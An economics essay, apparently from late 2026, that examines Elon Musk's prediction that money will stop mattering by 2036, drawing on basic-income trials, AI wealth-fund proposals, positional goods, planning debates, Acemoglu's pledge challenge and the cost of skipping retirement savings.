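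People who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 fewer hours per week than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job. Elizabeth Rhodes, who ran the study, said in a report excerpted by MishTalk that they spent most of the money on basic necessities. Their stress and food insecurity fell, but these improvements largely faded after the first year.

In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly started a much longer trial in 2016. Researchers randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups. All adults in 44 villages were to get about $22.50 a month for 12 years. Those in another 80 villages were to get the same monthly amount for two years, those in 71 were to get a lump sum of about $500, and those in the other 100 were to get nothing. After two years, the researchers, including the economist Abhijit Banerjee, found no overall fall in work, although many recipients had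 moved from working for wages to running small businesses.

Another Kenyan experiment is more useful for judging inflation. GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in 653 villages, and the payments equalled over 15 percent of the local economy's yearly output. Prices rose by only about 0.1 percent on average, and every dollar given raised local output by about $2.50. Shops and workers had time to spare, so they met the extra demand by producing more. The result is encouraging for cash payments generally, but the experiment differs from Musk's proposal because the money came from donors abroad, so Kenya did not have to create or tax any of it.

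Alaska's dividend is smaller, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, but it is permanent and goes to nearly everyone in the state. Marinescu and Damon Jones compared Alaska with similar states and found no effect on total employment, although part-time work became more common.

These studies make it hard to argue that people given money stop working or waste it. In *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment*, written for the conservative magazine National Review, Corinth and Joshua Bandoch (2026) urge the new Democratic Congress to reject basic income, partly because it would discourage work. The American trial gives that objection some support, since OpenResearch's $12,000 a year reduced working hours by 4 to 5 percent. If the effect grew in proportion, $60,000 would reduce them by more than 20 percent, though that is a crude extrapolation and the true figure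 could be higher or lower. Such a reduction would hardly matter if machines did most of the work, but it could matter a great deal before then. For example, a hospital that lost a fifth of its nursing hours in 2028 would not have robots to replace them.

The trials are much less informative about an economy without wages. In every trial, nearly everyone else kept working and producing what the recipients bought. A landlord in Dallas has no reason to raise rents because a few hundred people in Texas got $1,000 a month, but he might if all his tenants got $5,000. The American recipients mostly used the money to add to their wages, and they knew it would stop after three years, which is a good reason to keep a job. No trial has tested what happens to a town where nobody has a job and everybody depends on one payment that a legislature can cut.

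### Giving people shares instead of checks

Altman used to favor a basic income but changed his mind. In spring 2026 he said that a fixed cash payment "does not get at what we're really going to need", according to Weeks, and called for "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". He had earlier imagined giving every person a trillion tokens of AI output a year to use or sell.

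Share ownership differs from Musk's plan in who carries the risk and who has control. A check is a fixed sum until politicians change it, while a share pays more if AI companies do well, pays less if they don't, and can come with a vote. 席 prefers ownership because it gives people a claim on the wealth as companies create it, instead of redistributing it later. Musk replied that the public can already buy shares, but 席 doesn't think this settles the matter, because a stock market listing doesn't determine who can afford to buy or at what price.

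In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that could pay money directly to citizens. AI companies would donate shares to the fund, and industry sources expected each company to give 1 to 5 percent, according to Fortune (2026). By July OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Trump has also talked about voluntary stakes. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company, worth $60 billion. That is about $176 per American, and if the stake earned 5 percent a year, each person would get about $9 a year.

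Senator Bernie Sanders wants much more. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. It would cover those with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5 percent dividend would pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each.

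But Munis pointed out that some of the most valuable AI companies were unprofitable and so had no profits to pay out as dividends. The fund could sell shares instead, but that would gradually reduce the public's stake. The bill had no cosponsors in June. The Congressional Research Service warns in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional, and critics told The Center Square that it would drive AI companies abroad. Altman told Sanders that he supports public ownership but not a 50 percent stake.

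Even this fund would be far too small to pay for a universal high income. To pay everyone $60,000 a year from a 5 percent return, it would need $408 trillion, 58 times Sanders's estimate. Only growth on the scale Musk predicts could produce that. Public ownership also gives the government a reason to protect the companies' profits, as Axios noted, which could make it more reluctant to regulate them.

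Other proposals stay closer to existing policy. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, governments could finance a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, campaigned on an "AI dividend" from AI companies' profits, which *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* (Knight, 2026) describes as the center of his economic platform. Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, has said the country will need "some sort of UBI" (universal basic income) and lifelong retraining to cushion industries that disappear. Rogelberg reported that the government was considering a basic income for workers in areas highly exposed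 to AI, so it might not be universal.

Two American bills deal with unemployment more directly. One would tax AI tokens and spend the money on jobs in housing construction, infrastructure and care if AI causes mass unemployment, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). It assumes that people will still have useful work to do, which Musk denies. The other, from Senator Ron Wyden, would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks instead of the usual maximum of 26 when the jobless rate reaches 8.5 percent, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). The extension would help someone who is between jobs for a year but do little for someone whose occupation has permanently disappeared.

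### Paying people money that will not matter

The government checks Musk predicts make sense only while people still need money, so they would probably come during the transition that he expects to end around 2036. That timing reconciles the checks with his prediction that money will end, but governments would have to send them in the years when they can least afford to.

Office jobs would disappear first, and Musk estimates that AI without robots would add at most 30 percent to output. If that gain were spread over ten years on top of ordinary growth, the government could create about $5,000 per person a year without pushing inflation above 2 percent. It could create much less if banks kept creating most of the money. An accountant who lost a $90,000 job in 2029 would get a check for $5,000, while rent and groceries would still cost about as much as they do now.

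Paying only the people who lose their jobs would be far cheaper. If 10 percent of America's 160 million workers lost theirs, paying each of them $60,000 a year would cost $960 billion, or about 3 percent of output. Taxes could cover that even if robots added nothing to output. The payment would no longer be universal, though, and someone would have to decide who qualifies. Marinescu notes that unemployment insurance requires previous employment, which excludes young people who never got a first job, and the evidence so far suggests that they may be the first to suffer. The payment would also give people a strong reason to leave any job that paid less than $60,000.

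People might still need government checks after 2036. If robots have made food, clothes and furniture almost free by then but landlords still charge rent, tenants will need checks to pay it.

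## The prediction that money will not matter by 2036

In The Economist's recording, Musk argues in only a few sentences that money will not matter, ending with the question "What do you need money for in that case?"

In steps, the argument is:

1. People want money only because it buys goods and services.
2. By 2036, machines will supply more goods and services than people can consume.
3. If there is more than enough of everything, people can have what they want without paying for it.
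4. So nobody will need money in 2036.

Musk did not state step 3, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. A supermarket often has more bread than its customers will eat and throws some away at closing time, but it still charges for every loaf.

Bellofiore and Vertova (2026), in *The billionaire who did away with money*, accuse Musk of confusing "the ability to produce with the right to access". The two economists, writing for the Marxist journal Historical Materialism, point out that the world already knows how to produce enough food for everyone, but people still starve because access depends on money, property, war and borders. Musk could answer that food still costs something to produce, and that people would give it away more readily if it cost nothing. That is probably true of bread, but the owners of the machines would still have to decide to give it away.

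Musk expects companies to spread the gains from AI as they look for customers. But if money is worthless in 2036, the owner of a robot factory gains nothing by making a refrigerator for a stranger. The stranger would have to rely on the owner's generosity, a law, public ownership of the factory, or an AI that chooses to make refrigerators for people. Musk seems to be counting on the AI. He told Minton Beddoes that humans are unlikely to be in control in ten years and that AI should want them to be happy. If so, his prediction about money depends on whether developers can build such an AI, which is a separate problem from building enough robots.

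The problem of ownership does not arise in Iain Banks's Culture novels, which Musk recommends. Bellofiore and Vertova note that the society Banks imagines has no private property as we understand it, no wage labor and no money. Musk's version keeps the machine minds and the abundance but leaves out these social arrangements.

In November 2025, Musk gave the podcaster Nikhil Kamath a different argument for the same conclusion. According to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), he called money "an information system for labor allocation". He said a trillion dollars would be useless to someone stranded on a desert island, because there is no labor to allocate. By this argument, money would be useless everywhere once robots do all the work.

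This argument requires full automation, but not that people have everything they want. However, the castaway's money is useless because there is nobody to trade with. If a second castaway controls the island's only spring, the two might well start trading, even if neither works for the other. People also use money to allocate land, copper and machines. In a fully automated economy, somebody would still have to decide whether the robots build a hospital or a stadium.

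### What it would mean for money not to matter

Musk's prediction could mean that money disappears, so shops have no prices and nobody earns a wage. It could mean that money still exists but everyone has plenty of it. Or it could mean only that money no longer limits ordinary consumption, so food, clothes and taxi rides are free or nearly free, but a family still pays for a house by the sea.

Musk has said things that fit each version. He told Kamath that he wasn't sure we would have money at all, but a universal high income would give everyone plenty of it. In December 2026 he said that money might survive in a limited role, which fits the mildest version best.

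In that mild sense, money has been losing importance for a long time. In 1901 American families spent about 43 percent of their budgets on food and 23 percent on housing. By the early 2000s they spent 13 percent on food and 33 percent on housing. Food had become much cheaper relative to incomes, and families spent part of the savings on larger homes in better places. But few would have said that money mattered less to them than it had to their great-grandparents.

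### How the prediction got its date

Musk has predicted abundance for years. At the Viva Technology conference in 2024, he said there would be "no shortage of goods or services" (Fortune, 2026). His earlier statements about money were vague about timing. He told Kamath that money would disappear "long term", and before SpaceX's listing in June 2026 he told Peter Diamandis that it would one day stop being relevant (Fortune, 2026).

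That same month he wrote on X that "Mass and energy will take the place of dollars", according to Business Today's *Could AI make money irrelevant?* (2026). He expected this to happen long before AI could use a millionth of the sun's power. That is about 20 million times what humanity uses now, so "long before" could mean almost any date.

The year 2036 came from Minton Beddoes, who opened the interview by asking what the world would be like in ten years. Musk may have meant the date seriously, but another interviewer might have asked about 2046.

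He was less definite in the months that followed. In early August he recorded the Builders conversation with Walter Isaacson, which came out on October 20. In *ИИ без гроша в кармане*, a report for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Kuznetsova (2026) quotes him doubting that money will keep any value, but he was talking about what his descendants would inherit after several generations. Business FM's *Илон Маск: в будущем деньги будут неактуальны* (2026) reported that he expects physical measures such as power and energy to replace currency, and that Sam Altman disagreed.

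In an interview that the Chinese state broadcaster China Media Group released in late September, Musk said it was "not clear to me that money will even matter in the future". *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* (Fore, 2026) says that Musk has kept pushing back the date for abundance.

Musk returned to a ten-year deadline at Tesla's shareholder meeting on December 3, 2026. RIA Novosti (2026) reports in *Маск прокомментировал свое заявление о вымирании традиционных денег* that he said traditional money might stop being relevant in ten years. Paper money could stay in limited use, like gold and silver, but would lose its major role in the economy. When the statement drew attention, he wrote on X, "Remind me in 10 years".

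This is a much weaker prediction than the one he made to Kamath. Gold matters a great deal to the people and central banks who hold trillions of dollars' worth of it as savings, even though hardly anyone buys groceries with it. The Russian news agency also says one of Musk's reasons was the need for more convenient payments, which has nothing to do with abundance. If people switched from banknotes and bank transfers to a faster system, they would still be using money.

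Musk invited people to check his prediction in ten years, but the result will depend on which version they check. If shops still have prices in December 2036, money has not disappeared. Checking the mildest version would mean finding out whether ordinary households still have to budget for food, clothes and electricity.

### What money does besides paying for things

Musk's argument is strongest for money as a means of payment. People already use libraries, playgrounds, drinking fountains and Wikipedia without paying each time. If robots made shirts as cheaply as a fountain supplies water, shops might not bother to charge for them.

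But employers also use money to get people to do things they would rather not do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, quotes someone on X who objected that police officers, doctors and nurses will not work for free. If machines can do all those jobs, nobody will have to. But if groceries become free in 2034 and hospitals still need human nurses at night, the hospitals will have to offer them something they can't get for free. Money would keep its value among nurses as long as it bought such things.

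Money is also a unit of account. A city that can build either a tram line or two schools still needs some way to compare them, even if both will be free to use.

As for storing value, Musk told Kamath that nobody can really store wealth, only "accumulate numbers" in a database that give other people a reason to act. For a whole society, this is partly right. The nursing and hot meals that old people need in 2050 will have to come from people and machines working in 2050, however many dollars everyone has saved. But an individual's savings still help determine who gets the meals. Kuznetsova reports that Musk repeated his advice not to save for retirement 10 or 20 years away. Someone who saves and turns out not to need the money will have given up a few vacations, but someone who follows his advice could be poor in old age if his prediction is 15 years too early.

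His remark about numbers in a database also undermines the first step of his argument. If money gives other people a reason to act, some people will want it for influence as well as consumption. Bellofiore and Vertova make the same objection, that wealth gives its owner the power to invest and so to decide what gets built. A person who has all the food and clothing they want may still want to decide where the next city goes.

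### Ten households and one lakeside house

Kamath also objected that people are competitive and judge what they have against what others have, so "enough is not enough". Musk said he wasn't sure what people would compete for, because nobody can see past the singularity. When Kamath mentioned that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, Musk agreed that nobody wants ten marshmallows. This is a good reason to think that people can have enough of things like marshmallows, which they enjoy regardless of how many their neighbors have, but the value of some other things depends on what other people have.

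Nobody can make more of some goods, because their value lies in their place or rank. Examples include the top job in an orchestra and a house on a particular shore. Economists call these *positional goods*, a term the economist Fred Hirsch introduced in 1976.

Suppose all manufactured goods are free and ten households want the same lakeside house. Each receives the same income from the government and can spend it only on things that are still scarce, such as land, concert seats and other people's time. The household that wants the house least would pay $3,000 a year to live there, the next $6,000, and so on up to $30,000 for the household that wants it most.

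If the owner rents the house to the highest bidder, the household that wants it most gets it for just over the $27,000 that its closest rival is willing to pay. This seems fair enough while incomes are equal. If one household owns shares in a robot company, it can outbid a family that wants the house far more.

Giving everyone bigger government payments wouldn't stop money from mattering for a house like this, whatever the amount. If everyone's income doubled and there was nothing new to spend it on, the households would bid about twice as much. The rent would rise to about $54,000, and the same nine households would still be outbid.

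A lottery treats the households equally, but the one that wants the house most has only a 10 percent chance of winning it. On average, the winner would value the house at $16,500 a year, just over half as much as the keenest household does. The winner might then trade the house for the keenest household's city apartment and a season of concert seats. Both would be better off, but this would be barter, which is so inconvenient that it is largely why people use money.

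With a queue, the house goes to whoever will wait longest. If each household finds an hour in line as unpleasant as losing $10, the one that wants the house most has to wait about 2,700 hours, or 112 days around the clock, to outlast its closest rival. That is as bad for it as paying the $27,000 rent, but the wait gives nobody any money, whereas the rent could have been shared among the other nine households at $3,000 each. If people may send robots to wait for them, the length of the wait has little to do with how much anyone wants the house.

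A committee or an AI could instead rank the households, perhaps by medical need or by how long they have lived nearby. Doctors allocate donor kidneys by similar rules, and few people would prefer an auction. But somebody has to choose the criteria, and applicants learn how to meet them. The Soviet Union kept rents very low and assigned many apartments through workplaces and local officials, so the right job or friend often helped people get an apartment more than money did.

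Robots could reduce the problem by digging more lakes. Some of the nine losing households might be happy beside an artificial lake, but a household that wants to live next to its grandparents would not. Musk told China Media Group that "if you want a castle, robots will build you a castle". He may eventually be right about the building itself, but the land would be harder to provide. Windsor Castle covers about 5 hectares, and a castle that size for every four people would take up roughly all the habitable land on Earth, leaving none for farms.

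### Andersson's comparison with Marx

Fredrik NG Andersson, an economist at Lund University in Sweden, thinks Musk's idea is worth taking seriously but finds the ten-year timeline much easier to question. In *Musk, Marx and a future without money*, an interview on the website of the university's economics school, LUSEM, he describes money as largely a response to scarcity, a way to divide what an economy can produce among different activities and consumers. If technology radically reduced scarcity, consumers would no longer need money to determine how much they may consume. Andersson accepts that abundance would make money less important but doubts that abundance can ever be complete.

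Musk's prediction reminds him of Karl Marx, who also imagined a society in which markets and money would eventually lose their function. Marx wanted people to own the means of production collectively and organize production according to need. Musk would leave ownership as it is and let private companies build so many machines that money and markets are no longer needed.

Marx, like Musk, thought abundance had to come first. In 1875 he wrote that society could distribute goods according to need only after production had become much more abundant. Until then, workers would receive certificates for the hours they had worked and exchange them for goods. Marx's plan for the transition had little detail, but Musk mostly leaves the transition out.

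Andersson's main objection is that some things will stay scarce no matter what robots can do, such as land in central Stockholm, London or New York, and people's time and attention. He also mentions energy and natural resources, which robots need too.

Human attention is more limited than it may seem. If everyone in a town of 10,000 people wanted each of the others to listen to them for one hour a year, each person would have to listen for 9,999 hours, but a year has only 8,760. An AI can listen patiently, and that may be enough for many purposes, but not for someone who wants their own daughter to listen.

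*Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?* (Gudmundsson, 2026), a Swedish version of the interview, includes more of his reasons. AI and robots will not have the same impact everywhere, and law and politics move more slowly than technology. An almost unlimited number of people can share a digital service, but not everyone who wants a beach plot, a Van Gogh or a particular vintage wine can have one. Environmental damage, climate change and natural disasters could also make some goods scarcer.

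Land is a stronger example than an original Van Gogh. A robot may one day paint a copy that no visitor can tell from the original, and most people would be content with that. But everyone has to live somewhere, and where they live affects which friends, schools and hospitals they can reach.

Musk's own account adds another possible source of scarcity. He told Kamath that once AI has satisfied every want humans can think of, AI and robots will do things for each other. They would need land, metal and energy too, so a family could end up competing with a data center for a lakeshore.

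Andersson concludes that scarcity is unlikely to disappear, so someone will still have to decide who gets what. He still expects large changes. If work and income become less closely linked, people may work shorter hours, owning capital may matter more, and the case for spreading its ownership may get stronger. He also thinks a citizens' income is plausible even if money survives. He points out that the question of distribution remains even in Musk's vision of the future, which includes a universal high income.

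Andersson's criticism is convincing against the claim that money will disappear. It is much weaker against the claim that people will stop worrying about the price of ordinary goods, which he doesn't really dispute except for the date.

### How producers would know what to make

Somebody has to decide what the machines should make and which materials they should use, as well as how to divide up the finished goods.

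In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that an economy without markets for land, materials and machines could not sensibly decide how to use them. Suppose an engineer can build a bridge with 500 tonnes of steel, or with 200 tonnes of steel and 3,000 tonnes of concrete. The engineer can't tell from the tonnages alone which design is less wasteful, because adding tonnes of steel to tonnes of concrete doesn't give a useful total. At $800 a tonne for steel and $60 for concrete, the materials cost $400,000 for the steel bridge and $340,000 for the mixed one. If steel falls to $500, the figures become $250,000 and $280,000, and the steel bridge is the better choice. The comparison is useful because carmakers and shipyards want the same steel, so its price reflects what they could do with it.

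Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, added in 1945 that no central office could collect the knowledge behind such prices, because it is scattered among millions of people. In his example, a tin mine closes and a can maker on another continent uses less tin because the price has risen, without needing to know why.

Giving finished goods away wouldn't solve this problem, because a tonne of steel used in a bridge can't also be used in a hospital. Mises and Hayek's argument would stop mattering only if steel, electricity and land were also practically unlimited, but energy and materials will almost certainly still be limited in 2036.

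One reply is that a computer could do the planning. The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1960s that computers could solve the equations that markets solve slowly by trial and error. That was hopeless with the computers and data of his time but is far more plausible with AI. Sensors could report a mine closure within seconds, and an AI could redesign a million products to use less tin. Large retailers already plan how millions of products move within their own companies, although they rely on market prices for nearly everything they buy.

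AI planning might well do without customers' money, but it would still need something like prices. Around 1940 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed a method for finding the best use of limited resources. It gives each resource a number that measures how much one more unit of that resource would improve the whole plan. Economists now call this number a *shadow price*.

For example, an extra tonne of copper might connect 20 homes to the power grid or provide motors for 10 robots. If people value a robot as much as three connections, the copper should go to the robot factory, because 10 robots are worth as much as 30 connections. The shadow price of copper is then 30 connections a tonne, and the planner should refuse it for any use worth less. An AI could do these calculations without charging anyone. Money would no longer be a means of payment, but the AI would still need a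 unit of account.

The AI also has to find out that a robot is worth three connections. Even if it knows people's tastes very well, people have a reason to exaggerate when they give up nothing by asking. If it asks the ten households to rate the lakeside house out of ten, all of them will probably say ten. If each household instead has 100 points a year to spend on everything scarce, the bids will show which one wants the house most. But points that people can spend on whatever they want are very close to money.

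Feeding America, a network of charities that gives away donated food, had a similar problem. Until 2005 it offered each load to the next food bank in line, so one that needed cereal might be offered potatoes. Then it created an internal currency that food banks could use to bid for loads. The food banks had no interest in profit and the food was a gift, but a currency still helped them get what they needed.

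Bellofiore and Vertova ask who decides which needs count, a question that better planning can't settle. Their example is the choice between decent transport and colonies on Mars. An AI can find the most efficient way to provide either, but someone has to decide how much each is worth, or let the AI decide. In an economy that uses money, richer people have more influence over that decision. This is a serious drawback, but removing money would not by itself give everyone an equal say.

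### Energy as a currency

Musk has suggested that energy could replace money. He told Kamath that energy is "the true currency" because no government can create it by passing a law, and that power generation would probably serve as a de facto currency. In his June post, he named mass as well as energy.

If everyone received 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month in an account, and each product were priced at the energy needed to make it, people would pay 10 kilowatt-hours for a shirt, compare that price with a lamp's, and save what was left for the next month. The kilowatt-hours would be a form of money, because people would use them as a means of payment, a unit of account and a store of value.

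A government could make the accounts less like money by letting the credits expire and forbidding people to transfer them. The North American Technocracy movement proposed energy certificates of this kind in the 1930s. Musk's grandfather Joshua Haldeman was active in its Canadian branch. Marx said his labor certificates would not be money because they would not circulate. A shop would cancel them rather than spend them again. By that definition, the energy certificates would not be money either. But people could still run out of them before the end of the month, and to anyone who did, they would matter as much as dollars do now.

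Energy is also a poor guide to what things are worth. The lakeside house takes no more energy to build than the same house beside a highway, so both would cost the same and all ten households would still apply for the one on the lake. A Van Gogh would be free, since it already exists. To ration such things, sellers would have to charge more than the energy used to make them, and the kilowatt-hour would then be only the name of the currency. Adding mass would require an exchange rate between kilowatt-hours and kilograms, and a kilogram of sand isn't worth as much as a kilogram of copper.

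Kamath also objected that energy can't be a store of wealth if satellites with solar panels make it free and abundant. Musk replied that nobody can really store wealth anyway, but that doesn't show that energy could work as a currency. Nobody will accept energy as payment if it is plentiful enough to make everything free, so it can serve as a currency only while some things still aren't free.

He also told Kamath that AI and robots will "decouple from the monetary system" once they can mine materials and make the chips, solar panels and robots needed to build more of themselves. Whoever owned such a system would need to buy very little, rather like a large medieval estate that grew its own food and made its own tools. But everyone else would still need some way to obtain what it made. The owners of two such systems might also want to trade if one had plenty of copper and the other plenty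 of lithium.

An energy currency would also fit badly with Musk's plan for government payments. He likes energy as a currency because governments can't create it at will, but he wants the Treasury to pay people by creating dollars. If energy replaced the dollar, the government would have to generate the power it gave away or take it from those who generated it. Musk also told Kamath that countries would become "anachronistic" in this future. If so, it is unclear who would send the payments.

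## Acemoglu's pledge and other tests of whether people act on the prediction

On July 27, 2026, four days after The Economist published the interview, the economist Daron Acemoglu suggested on X that Musk pledge his wealth, then about $1 trillion, to charity by 2036 at the latest. Acemoglu, whose low estimate of AI's effect on growth came up earlier, won a Nobel prize in 2024. *A Nobel economist challenged Elon Musk to donate his entire $1T fortune* (Lake, 2026) quotes him as writing that the pledge would "establish with great credibility your belief in the powers of AI". He wanted an impartial body to approve the charities, and Gizmodo quoted him saying that the pledge would also reassure people who worry about the political influence of billionaires.

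Musk wrote the same day, "I am actually going to do something along these lines!" He was replying to the author Gad Saad, who had quoted Acemoglu's post, according to Webull. Musk did not say what he had in mind.

### What Musk did next

The closest thing to a follow-up came on October 19, when Musk promised to give every child in America one of his SpaceX shares in 2027, as "the first of many". According to Burleigh (2026), in *Billionaire Elon Musk says he’ll give every kid in America shares*, the shares for about 72 million children would be worth $10.5 billion and make up 1.5 percent of his 4.8 billion shares. If he repeated the gift every year, his shares would last until 2093. Chapman (2026), in *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company*, noted that he gave no details of how it would work.

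Musk does not seem to have meant this gift as an answer to Acemoglu. Anthropic had just announced that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, and Musk had recommended "giving the shares directly to the public" instead. The gift would go to families, not charities, and would be about 1 percent of what Acemoglu asked for. By early December 2026, Musk had announced nothing closer to Acemoglu's proposal.

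It is also an odd gift from someone with his views. A child who is eight in 2027 will turn 18 in 2037, a year after he predicts money will stop mattering. When the investor Ray Dalio pledged money to children's savings accounts in December 2025, Musk said there would be "no poverty" in the future. In *Elon Musk says there will be 'no poverty' in the future*, Pringle (2025) took this to imply that the pledge was unnecessary. A share might still be useful in Musk's future if it gave its owner a claim on what the robots make, but he has not said that it would.

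Musk's past giving is small relative to his wealth. *Elon Musk's $16 billion foundation gave away $400 million in 2025* (Tronco, 2026) reports that the Musk Foundation gave away nearly $400 million that year, more than three quarters of it to a nonprofit he set up to run a school in Texas. That was about 0.05 percent of his fortune. These gifts came before his exchange with Acemoglu, so they can't show whether he is keeping his word. Musk had already signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, promising to give away most of his wealth during his lifetime or in his will, so Acemoglu's proposal would mainly have added a deadline.

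### What a pledge would show

A promise is good evidence of a belief if it would be expensive for someone who didn't hold that belief. Suppose a trillionaire is 95 percent sure that money will be worthless in 2036. For him, promising to give away $1 trillion that year has an expected cost of $50 billion, because he sees only a 5 percent chance that the money will still have value. If he were only 10 percent sure, the expected cost would be $900 billion, and he would be much less likely to make the promise.

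Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, pointed out that if money does not matter in 2036, Musk "may not have a trillion to give away" (Webull quotes her post). The charities would therefore benefit only if Musk turned out to be wrong, which makes the pledge a fair bet on his prediction.

The pledge would also have to be binding. The Giving Pledge is not legally enforceable, so Musk would prove little by signing another pledge like it. He could instead put his shares in an irrevocable trust that transfers them to charities in 2036.

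If he refused, it would be hard to tell why. Shares carry votes as well as a claim on profits, and someone who expects robots to do all the work might care a great deal about controlling the robots even if dollars were worthless. Musk told Tesla's investors in October 2025 that he was uncomfortable building a "robot army" without a strong influence over it. A trust could partly solve this problem by letting him vote the shares until 2036 while reserving their value for charity, but he would still lose the votes that year.

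Musk might also be unsure of the date. If he is 60 percent confident in the 2036 date, the pledge would cost him an expected $400 billion, so he could decline it and still think he is probably right. Or he may dislike charities. Internazionale's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), a translation of an article from The Economist, reports that he sees his companies as his great contribution to humanity. On that view, giving away the shares would do harm whatever happens to money.

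### Selling shares and launching a payments app

Gopinath also asked why Musk's fortune is "worth a trillion today". Most of a share's value comes from profits many years away. If a company's profits grow by 5 percent a year and investors want a return of 8 percent, only about a quarter of the share price comes from the next ten years. The rest comes from later profits, which would be worth nothing to shareholders if money no longer mattered. For SpaceX, whose investors are counting on much faster growth, even more of the value lies after 2036. Minton Beddoes asked Musk how his companies would earn money in 2036, which amounts to asking what those investors had bought, and he did not tell her.

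Selling the shares, however, fits the prediction fairly well. A company that expected dollars to be worthless in 2036 should sell claims on its later profits now and spend the money on rockets and data centers while suppliers still accept dollars. It is harder to explain why Musk is keeping his own 4.8 billion shares, unless he wants them for control.

His pay has the same ambiguity. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a plan that could give him about 424 million more shares over ten years. To get them all, he has to raise the company's market value to $8.5 trillion and meet other targets, including delivering a million robots. The plan ends in 2035, just before he predicts that money will become irrelevant. But the shares would also raise his stake to roughly a quarter of Tesla, and he has said that he wants the votes more than the money.

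The Israeli newspaper Globes, in *רובוטים וכלכלת העתיד* (2026), pointed out another apparent contradiction: Musk believes money will have no value but is launching an app for transferring it. This is weak evidence against him, because he accepts that people will need money until 2036, and a payments business can earn plenty in ten years.

### The advice not to save for retirement

Musk has also advised other people to act on his prediction. He said on Peter Diamandis's podcast in January 2026, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. He added that saving would be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true". In October he wrote, without that condition, that "saving money for the distant future is pointless", according to Pavithran (2026) in *Elon Musk's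 bold AI prediction*.

"Any" is far too weak a condition. If AI takes over office work and nothing else he predicts comes true, a laid-off accountant of 55 will need her savings more than ever. The falling prices he predicts would also be a reason to save, because each dollar saved would buy more later.

For example, a 47-year-old who takes home $60,000 a year and plans to retire in 2046 could save $6,000 a year in bonds that pay 2.95 percent above inflation. He could then spend the savings over 20 years of retirement, on top of $24,000 a year from Social Security. All amounts are in today's prices.

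| | Money stops mattering in 2036 | Money still matters |
|---|---|---|
| He saves from now on | He gives up $6,000 a year for ten years and gets nothing for it | He retires on $34,700 a year |
| He follows Musk's advice until 2036 | He loses nothing | He spends $6,000 more a year until 2036, then starts saving and retires on $28,600 a year |

If he follows the advice and the prediction fails, he loses about $6,100 a year throughout retirement, even though he starts saving again in 2036. Ignoring the advice would be unpleasant but not ruinous if the prediction comes true, since he would give up a tenth of his spending for ten years.

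The better choice depends on how likely he thinks the prediction is. Suppose that an extra dollar does him half as much good when he has twice as much to spend, and that he cares equally about every year of his life. He should then stop saving only if he is more than about 73 percent sure that money will stop mattering by 2036. Employer contributions to his savings, or a tax break, would raise that threshold.

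Many people have less room for error than he does. In a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, only 55 percent of American adults had enough emergency savings to cover three months of expenses, and fewer than half could pay an unexpected $2,000 bill from savings.

### What interest rates imply

Most people will never announce whether they believe Musk, but their decisions to save and borrow affect interest rates. Economists usually describe the connection with the Ramsey rule, named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

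*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, the return on a loan after inflation, and *g* is the yearly growth people expect in their consumption. Impatience, *ρ* (rho), is the return people would want for waiting a year even if they expected to be no richer by then. *θ* (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. When *θ* is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, as in the retirement example.

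A couple who expect to be ten times richer in 2036 have little reason to save for that year. They would rather borrow to renovate the kitchen now and repay the loan out of their much larger income. If millions of people think the same way, there will be many borrowers and few lenders, and interest rates will rise until enough people are willing to lend.

If *ρ* is 1 percent and *θ* is 1, expected growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 3 percent. Tenfold growth in ten years is 23 percent a year under the formula's continuous compounding (equivalent to the 25.9 percent used earlier), so the real interest rate would be about 24 percent.

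The US Treasury sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a real interest rate. The ten-year yield was 2.95 percent on December 3, 2026 (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). Buyers of these bonds are lending until 2036 and seem to expect growth of about 2 percent a year. If *θ* is 2, also a common assumption, the same yield would imply growth of only 1 percent.

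But investors don't have to be certain either way. The table shows the ten-year real rate if they give Musk's prediction some chance of coming true and otherwise expect 2 percent growth, with *ρ* at 1 percent and *θ* at 1:

| Chance that investors give the prediction | Tenfold economy by 2036 | Money worthless by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
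| 50% | 8.8% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 24% | no rate is high enough |

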